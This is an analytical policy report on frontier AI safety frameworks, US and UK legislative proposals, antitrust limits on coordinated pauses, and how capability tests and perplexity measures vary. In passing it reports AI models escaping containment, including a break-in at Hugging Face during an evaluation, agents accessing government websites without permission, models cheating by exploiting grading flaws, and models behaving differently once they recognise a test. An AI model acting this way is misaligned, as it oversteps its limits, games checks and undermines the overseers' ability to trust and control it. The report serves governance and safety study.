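The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, mapped the companies' frameworks onto the EU Code in November 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions it used, and OpenAI has added its compliance document, so the mapping is a poor guide to how well the current texts fit the Code. Anthropic's voluntary policy probably fits less well than before on at least one point, because companies are meant to set out safeguards tier by tier under the Code, and Anthropic stopped doing so in February 2026.

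### The FRONTIER Act

Members of both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would keep California's basic design and add federal minimum requirements for frameworks, outside judgement of whether a framework is good enough, and a power to stop a model.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements, and would review them at least once a year. These requirements could turn a duty to publish into a common standard. But the bill specifies only which subjects they must cover, not how strict they must be, so they could also amount to a list of headings.

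The bill would require two kinds of outside check. Each year, an auditor with no financial interest in the company would check whether it had followed its own framework. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models that only the company's staff use. This goes further than Anthropic's own annual compliance review.

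The verifier would judge adequacy by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is one of the few attempts to put a rule for acceptable risk into law, but the rule is very permissive. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. The more useful a model is, the more danger the rule allows, even though most of the people in danger may get little of the benefit.

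Verifiers might also measure differently, because each would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments and could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That would give verifiers a good reason to be careful, but two companies could still face different tests, much as they do now, unless the minimum requirements were detailed.

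According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it, and then in court.

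In the earlier example, a company gained $2 billion by releasing a model two months before its rival. Under the bill, it could be fined at most $60 million for a single violation lasting 60 days, and up to $600 million for defying an emergency order for the same period, so it would still profit after either fine. The stronger deterrents are injunctions, which the government could ask a court to grant, and criminal liability for wilfully breaking an emergency order.

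The FRONTIER Act would define incidents more broadly than California's SB 53. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground. Under the bill, any loss of control of a frontier model would count, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it.

However, the least careful developer could escape some of the rules. The duty to have a framework depends on revenue, so an independent laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would not need one, however dangerous its internal models were. It would have to report incidents, and the government could issue an emergency order against it, but it would have no auditor or verifier to warn of danger. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if better algorithms let someone build a dangerous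 model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar Senate draft, which would create a legal duty of care for AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

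### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's five principles

In October 2026, the press learned that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. As CNA describes it, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. No other part of the government could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that other safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise it.

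On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for legislation. They would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

1. Companies would assess a model's risks when they begin to train it and when their staff begin to use it, as well as before its release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model with unacceptable risks.
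3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait, but the company could use the model for safety work in the meantime.
5. If a model crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

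The last principle is the if-then commitment from the companies' own frameworks, with the major change that a qualified government agency would set the thresholds. A single set of thresholds would replace the companies' different ones, but Amodei doesn't propose values for them, and choosing those values is the hardest part of the work.

A company might accept a longer waiting period under a law than it will adopt alone. Anthropic is testing a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), while Amodei wants the law to require at least four times as long. This fits his argument that competition limits how cautious one company can be, although Anthropic could already have chosen a longer wait and did not.

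His principles give regulators more power than Anthropic's October draft does, because regulators could act against an unacceptable risk before it became imminent. thezvi agrees with much of the proposal but thinks it lacks detail on who would judge the assessments and what would happen to a company that failed one.

Some critics want to ban superintelligent AI altogether rather than set a common standard for releasing it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. Others have shown little interest in new rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic.

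### Britain's plan for international standards

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on the same day that countries should agree on a "Manchester Compact" for AI safety. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and the target for an agreement is the summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

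Burnham proposed four guardrails:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

All three companies would say they share these aims, but a standard would have to specify details such as how quickly people must be able to stop a model and which experts may see the unredacted evidence. Some of these details may come from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, which is to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

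Britain has some advantages as a broker. It hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters, its government has technical staff, and it is not competing with the United States and China for the lead in AI. In a speech to the United Nations in September, Burnham offered to draft global principles and standards as an "honest broker" (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Burnham*). The day before, Norway and Finland had launched their own initiative for international control of AI, which more than 20 countries joined.

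A compact would bind companies only if governments wrote it into law. Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could prevent conflicting rules, but it also means British law may add little to the companies' obligations for at least another year.

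### Are governments too slow?

Amodei makes this objection in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The EU's experience supports him. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later.

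The usual reply is that a legislature should set the lasting duties and let an agency update the technical rules. The FRONTIER Act does this, but it would still take time. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the minimum requirements would be due in late August, and companies would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on the work, so a licence granted in December 2027 would give them until December 2028. Companies can revise their own frameworks much faster.

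Congress may also take a long time to pass anything. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory frameworks. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 56 Democrats in the Senate, fewer than the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and far fewer than the 67 needed to override a veto. Any bill would therefore need considerable Republican support.

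Law is slow, but it is still useful against dangers that last. A requirement to report incidents or admit an auditor will not become obsolete when a new model appears. The objection that law is too slow is much stronger against writing exact capability thresholds into a statute.

### Do governments know enough?

Most of the relevant experts work for the developers, which can pay far more than a government. A regulator without such experts might approve a weak safety case because it was long and technical, or block a safe model because it misunderstood a test.

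Governments can use outside experts, such as the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers or the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes. The verifiers would be entitled to unredacted records and access to staff, so they could know far more than an ordinary inspector, but they would depend on a handful of large developers for their business. The bill would therefore require an official auditor to report to Congress every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

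The private alternative, the planned Standards Authority, would face the same shortage of experts, since it would need people from the same small group to write its rules and certify its auditors. A government also has the advantage that it can compel a company to hand over information, which matters most when the company has something to hide.

### Whose rules would apply?

A developer may already have to comply with rules from the European Union, California and, from January, New York. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones. Their bill would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE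 Act and SB 315.

So far, the state laws mostly require the same things. Where their deadlines differ, a company can usually meet the strictest one everywhere. For example, a company with 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York can send both reports within 72 hours. Different forms and definitions create some unnecessary work. Serious conflicts would arise if one government required a company to publish information that another required it to keep secret, or approved a model that another had banned.

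A national law could also lower protection if it replaced stricter state rules with a weak minimum. Anthropic's position on overriding state laws has shifted. In June 2026, it wanted states to keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law, but its draft bill in October would have overridden some state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies would then not have one uniform set of rules, but a state could respond if the federal minimum proved too weak.

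## Why coordination has been slow, and the case for not hurrying it

More than three years after Anthropic published the first framework, the three companies still share no capability thresholds, even though their leaders say they want common standards. Commercial rivalry is the obvious explanation, but antitrust law, secrecy, frequent revision of the frameworks and shifts in US policy may also have contributed. Some people think the companies are right to take their time.

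### Commercial rivalry

Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their near-weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

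An earlier attempt at a pause also failed. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says this was because none of them could be confident the others would follow. That may be right, but Amodei also thought a pause made little sense at the time, so distrust was not the only reason.

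Rivalry explains some differences between the frameworks better than it explains others. OpenAI could lose many customers by promising to hold back a model while Google DeepMind released one, but it would lose none by measuring biological uplift against the same baseline as Google DeepMind.

### When trust is enough, and when it is not

In the earlier example, two companies were deciding whether to spend two more months testing a model, and a company that released while its rival waited took $2 billion of business from that rival. Now suppose that an early release by either company, A or B, might also cause an accident that turns customers and lawmakers against the whole industry. Each early release then brings both companies an expected loss.

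The first early release costs each company an expected $3 billion in Case 1 and $1 billion in Case 2. In both cases, a second early release adds $1 billion to each company's expected losses. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, compared with both companies waiting.

| What the companies do | Case 1: A | Case 1: B | Case 2: A | Case 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
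| A releases, B waits | −1 | −5 | +1 | −3 |
| A waits, B releases | −5 | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| Both release | −4 | −4 | −2 | −2 |

In Case 1, A should wait if B waits, because releasing would leave it $1 billion worse off. If B releases, A should release too, because it then loses $4 billion instead of $5 billion. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about countries racing to build superintelligence, calls this a trust dilemma. Both sides would rather cooperate, but neither wants to cooperate alone. With these numbers, A should wait if it thinks B is more likely than not to wait. Shared information, such as an auditor's report that B is still testing its model, could therefore be enough to persuade A to wait.

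In Case 2, A is $1 billion better off releasing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both release and each loses $2 billion, although both would have been better off if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about B would not change A's choice, but a penalty would if A expected it to exceed $1 billion.

The companies may also disagree about the danger. If A believes the figures in Case 1 and B believes those in Case 2, B will release, and A, expecting this, will release too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of competition between countries, includes a similar situation, in which the leader would pause but the country behind would rather use the pause to catch up.

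A greater danger does not necessarily make A more careful, either. If A expects B to release early, A will bear the cost of that first early release whatever it does. Even if the cost were $300 billion, A would still be $1 billion better off releasing too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the race to human-level AI, assuming that a player who waits does nothing to make a catastrophe less likely. That assumption is too pessimistic if the company that waits can develop safeguards its rival will adopt.

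Sometimes a company has reason to wait even if its rival doesn't wait. If A's own release would add more than $2 billion to A's expected losses whatever B did, A should wait even without an agreement.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in 2026 without an agreement to do so. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. That month, it also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites in Australia and the United States without permission, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

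Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company transferred dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

Neither company could count on its rivals to wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In both cases in the example, a company that expects its rival to go ahead should go ahead too. The 2026 pauses, however, look more like the situation in which waiting is worthwhile even if rivals go ahead. This makes sense for OpenAI, since more break-ins would have added to its own legal and commercial problems.

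But these pauses were short. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, and a company that waited that long alone would lose far more than it did in a short pause. The companies' statements about longer pauses fit the trust dilemma. Felstead notes that Anthropic had written by June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 30 November, OpenAI argued that, without common standards, it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that a developer that slows down alone cannot tell whether the others are slowing down too.

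Such statements are weak evidence, because a company that planned to go ahead anyway would also gain if its rivals believed it would wait. They would be more convincing if rivals could check them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training begins. Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. Even so, a pause that rivals cannot verify gives them little reason to wait too.

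The leading companies seem to face mainly a problem of trust, which auditors and shared information could reduce. Penalties matter more for companies that do not see the same danger. But OpenAI's November proposal depends on agreement between developers and, as Diario TI notes, does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

### What antitrust law allows

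Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts assess most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. But a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without considering the justification. A joint pause might count as restricting output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

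The risk depends on what the companies agree to do, according to Felstead and the law firm analysis Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company pauses by its own choice | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies do safety research together but set their own development timetables | Lower than for a joint slowdown, with partial protection under a law on joint research |
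| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests can trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failure can stop its rivals' work |
| Companies promise each other to pause | High; a court could find the agreement illegal per se |
| A law requires all of them to pause | Low, because they are obeying the law |

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that could use a shared auditor. Under the scheme, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead sees a problem with such schemes, because the promises, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also evidence that competitors made an agreement.

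A safety motive might not be enough to defend an agreement between the companies against an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might be more sympathetic if the danger were a catastrophe, but the companies would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

Common capability thresholds are probably less risky than a joint pause. If companies only agree on how to describe and test a dangerous capability, each can still decide what to do about it. The risk increases if they also agree to stop development at the threshold.

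In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chair Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both an antitrust exemption and new regulations, which could protect them from new competitors. He also used the phrase "moat digging", according to Fladgate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which sounds like much more than the waiver Amodei described.

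Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver. He said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Some antitrust experts agreed that existing law was flexible enough, and several pointed out that the authorities already let competitors share cybersecurity information. Lehane and Amodei could both be right if Lehane meant discussions and Amodei also had in mind limits on the pace of development.

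A federal waiver might not protect the companies fully, because state attorneys general do not have to follow federal enforcement decisions. Felstead considers a law passed by Congress the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term.

Antitrust law may help explain why there has been no joint pause, but not why the companies' thresholds differ. The companies have discussed safety in the Frontier Model Forum since 2023 and have planned a joint standards body without first obtaining an antitrust exemption.

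### Secrecy, revisions and US policy

Developers have commercial reasons to hide how their models work and how quickly they are improving. In thezvi's view, this is partly why they have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised. Secrecy makes it hard to know whether a rival is being careful, but companies can reduce it when they want to. OpenAI has published commercially sensitive figures on its models' progress, according to People Matters.

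OpenAI and Anthropic have also been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for weaknesses, according to Fladgate. The agreement could build trust, but it would not cover unreleased models, which matter most during a pause. Voluntary access can also end without notice. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, though most major developers had given the institute such access for years.

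Frequent revisions are another obstacle. Anyone who based a common standard on Anthropic's February 2026 policy would have had to check it against four more versions by July. But OpenAI's framework has not changed since April 2025, and the companies could have agreed on a threshold for known biological weapons and left the harder thresholds for later.

US policy has also been unpredictable, so companies hoping for federal support could not know whether they would get it. In June, Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require safety testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He also dismissed safety warnings as a hoax, but signed the White House accord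 later that month.

But the frameworks already differed in 2024, before these reversals, and the EU Code has since given all three companies the same list of dangers without making them adopt the same thresholds. Coordination may instead have been slow because, until 2026, none of the companies had much to gain by rewriting its tests to match a rival's.

### The case for keeping the frameworks separate

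Having different frameworks helps people find out what works. The beta version of OpenAI's framework rated models after adding safeguards, a method the company later abandoned. If everyone had adopted it in 2023, nobody would have had an alternative to compare it with. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early frameworks to the first version of a product, which a company releases to find problems and fix them. He suggests critics pay less attention to the frameworks' lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise them and whether they resolve open questions.

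This works only if people can compare the results. If one company reports how long it takes to find a jailbreak and another reports how many dangerous requests its monitors miss, nobody can tell whose safeguards are better. Companies could report the same information about failures and still choose different safeguards. The comparison with products is also limited, because the people harmed by a failed safeguard may never have chosen to use the model.

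The argument about early lock-in is more serious. Suppose the companies had written a joint standard in 2025, based on what their frameworks had in common. It would probably have concentrated on dangers after release and done little to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation. Every member, including those that found the old rules convenient, might then have had to agree to any change. Meanwhile, each could have told its critics that it was following best practice.

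Karnofsky warns that even pressure to follow voluntary standards can come too early. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, see a similar problem with laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute. Such laws can soon become outdated, and a regulator may struggle to update them.

Separate frameworks can become outdated too, as OpenAI's had by the time it rated Astra Critical. A common standard could expire after a fixed period unless its members renewed it, and it could let companies do more than the minimum. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose aiming rules at large developers instead of particular models, so that the rules still apply when the technology changes. The risk of lock-in is a good reason to delay setting a threshold for automated research, but a weaker reason to delay one for known weapons, where the companies' positions are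 already close.

A common standard could also favour the largest companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that on them, while one with $100 million would spend half. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such burdens would keep out new companies and create a cartel. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, which few start-ups could afford.

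Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, links his objection to the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

Exempting smaller developers would avoid much of the cost. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed rules only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. A growing company's costs would still rise suddenly when it crossed the thresholds, and the largest developers might still influence the tests.

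The effect of limits on the pace of development on competition depends on who has to wait. Rivals can catch up if only the leaders have to wait, but the leaders keep their advantage if everyone waits for the same length of time. Ferguson has more reason to be suspicious in the second case.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Some evidence supports this. Agents that break into other companies' systems can lead to lawsuits and frighten customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused though no rule required it, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it would not have been good for users.

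A company has a commercial incentive to prevent only the harm it would have to pay for. Suppose an early release would earn it $2 billion but carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm to the world is $10 billion. If the company is worth $100 billion and cannot lose more than that, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, so the release still looks profitable.

A company may also fail to notice the danger, as OpenAI did before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that they had failed to contain models, although each already had good commercial reasons to keep its models under control.

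## Whether capabilities and safeguards can be measured the same way in every company

Even if the three companies agreed that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, they could still disagree about whether a particular model had reached that level, because its score depends on how they test it. To rely on each other's results, they would have to agree on the tests as well as the threshold.

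### How one model can get different results

A model's score depends heavily on how testers elicit its capabilities. If a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at each task, a tester who allows one attempt will report a score of about 20%. If the attempts are independent, a tester who allows ten and counts any success will report about 89%. The better method depends on the danger being tested. A hacker can often try ten times and see which attack works, but a novice who gets ten different instructions for growing a pathogen may not know which to follow.

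Testers also need a version of the model that does not refuse. If a model could complete 70% of the tasks but refuses nine requests in ten at random, it will score 7%. That score mixes ability with safeguards, as the scores in OpenAI's beta framework did. A developer can reduce refusals in its own model, but an outside tester may have only the public version.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. If one company uses realistic tests and another uses obviously artificial ones, the first may find more misbehaviour even if the models are identical. In OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that he expects models to become more aware of evaluations, so this difficulty will probably grow.

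### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on one day

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. Astra ran with a different harness for each score. A harness is the software around a model that presents the task, supplies tools and carries out the model's actions.

The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher one came from its Provider Adapter harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information Astra keeps available as it works. If a company had to add safeguards at 80%, whether Astra needed them would depend on which harness was used.

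The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with Gemini, because the foundation treats it as the like-for-like figure. But customers and attackers will use whatever tools make Astra work best, so the higher score is a better guide to what they could do. The same problem arises in tests of dangerous abilities, although ARC-AGI-3 is not one of them. A common standard could require a shared harness for comparing models and the developer's best harness for deciding on safeguards.

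### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model might cheat, for example, by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks its work.

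A simplified example shows why the scoring rule matters. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds without cheating in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in the other 30.

| How the tester treats cheating | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Leaves those attempts out | 40 of 70 | 57% |
| As success | 70 of 100 | 70% |

Under the first rule, the model's time horizon is shorter than these tasks. Under the other two, it is longer.

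If evaluators count cheating as failure, they may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. If they count it as success, they assume that similar shortcuts exist outside the test. If they exclude the attempts where the model cheated, they assume it would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, although it may have cheated mostly on tasks it could not do.

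METR did not consider its June figures robust, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The result is therefore much better evidence that Sol could do work lasting about 11 hours than that it could do work lasting 71. But if a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, it could have chosen a scoring rule that put Sol above or below it. The company should at least report how often the model cheated, which is also evidence about the model's alignment.

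### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI has proposed a measure that avoids many of these choices. Pachocki's essay argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said perplexity, used with other evaluations, was the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds.

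Models read and write text in tokens, which can be words or parts of words. To calculate perplexity, a tester:

1. Takes a text that the model did not see in training.
2. Records the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it.
3. Converts each probability into bits. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two and 1/8 costs three, so a more surprising token costs more.
4. Divides the total bits by the number of tokens, then raises 2 to the power of the result.

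A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity. The second column below converts its figures assuming it uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
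|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | About 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | About 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | About 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 (future models) | About 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

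Pachocki thinks most new general abilities first appear in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data, and that later training draws them out. Ordinary benchmarks become useless once models score close to the maximum, but OpenAI has been able to track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts data, across many generations of models.

He also thinks AI could produce a sudden run of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, faster than researchers can improve monitoring. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

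thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, said such a limit would reflect gains in training efficiency, which the computing thresholds in current laws miss. He was unsure, though, that perplexity was exactly the right measure for limiting the pace of AI.

### The tokeniser problem

Companies cannot simply compare their existing perplexity figures, because perplexity is calculated per token and they use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Two models that each need 500 bits to predict the same 1,000-byte passage both score 0.5 bits per byte, but their perplexities differ if they split the passage into different numbers of tokens.

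| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 500 | 500 |
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Bits per token | 2 | 2.5 |
| Perplexity | 4 | About 5.7 |
| Bits per byte | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The models predict the passage equally well, but Model B's tokens are longer, so each token is harder to predict. If developers had agreed not to go below a perplexity of 5, only Model A would have crossed the limit. A company could move a model back above the limit by changing its tokeniser. Measuring bits per byte removes this difference because the passage has the same number of bytes with any tokeniser.

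A change of tokeniser may complicate comparisons even between OpenAI's own models. thezvi notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Microsoft has shown that models from two companies can be compared directly. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft and OpenAI use the same tokeniser, but Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said that comparisons with other companies might need bits per byte and would need different test texts.

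The choice of text matters because a model does better on the kinds of text it has trained on. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival's model that trained on less code could score worse without being less capable. Pachocki admits that this sample is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on.

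A common test would therefore need several kinds of text that every developer could use but none had trained on. An independent body could commission new material and keep it secret until the test. Until such a test exists, thezvi thinks it would be useful for each company to publish the trend for its own models, even if nobody can compare levels between companies. The trends could help with the thresholds for automated AI research, which mostly depend on how fast a company is progressing.

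### What perplexity misses

Perplexity does not capture improvements a developer makes after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In OpenAI's graph, thezvi finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set somewhat below GPT-4's score would probably have allowed GPT-5.2, despite the capabilities OpenAI had added through reasoning and later training.

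A single score also cannot identify a particular danger. Suppose two developers build equally good models, but one removes virology papers from its training data. The two models could get nearly the same score on computer code, although the one trained without those papers knows much less about pathogens. Google DeepMind researchers also point out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports.

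It is also hard to know where to set a limit. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. The lowest possible log-perplexity is also unknown, because some text is inherently unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining error if the minimum were 0.6, but only about a sixth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects small gains to bring larger increases in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

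According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape could come from the way OpenAI measured perplexity. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

These weaknesses make perplexity a poor substitute for tests of biological or cyber abilities, but it is more promising as an early warning. Companies could agree to run a full set of tests on any model below a certain number of bits per byte before staff use it widely, and then apply the specific thresholds to the results. They would still need another trigger for models that improve mainly through later training.

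### Monitorability as the first condition

OpenAI proposes that the conditions for passing the first threshold focus on monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It argues that models have become harder to monitor as they became more capable. A developer that cannot tell what a model is doing also has less reason to trust the model's other test results.

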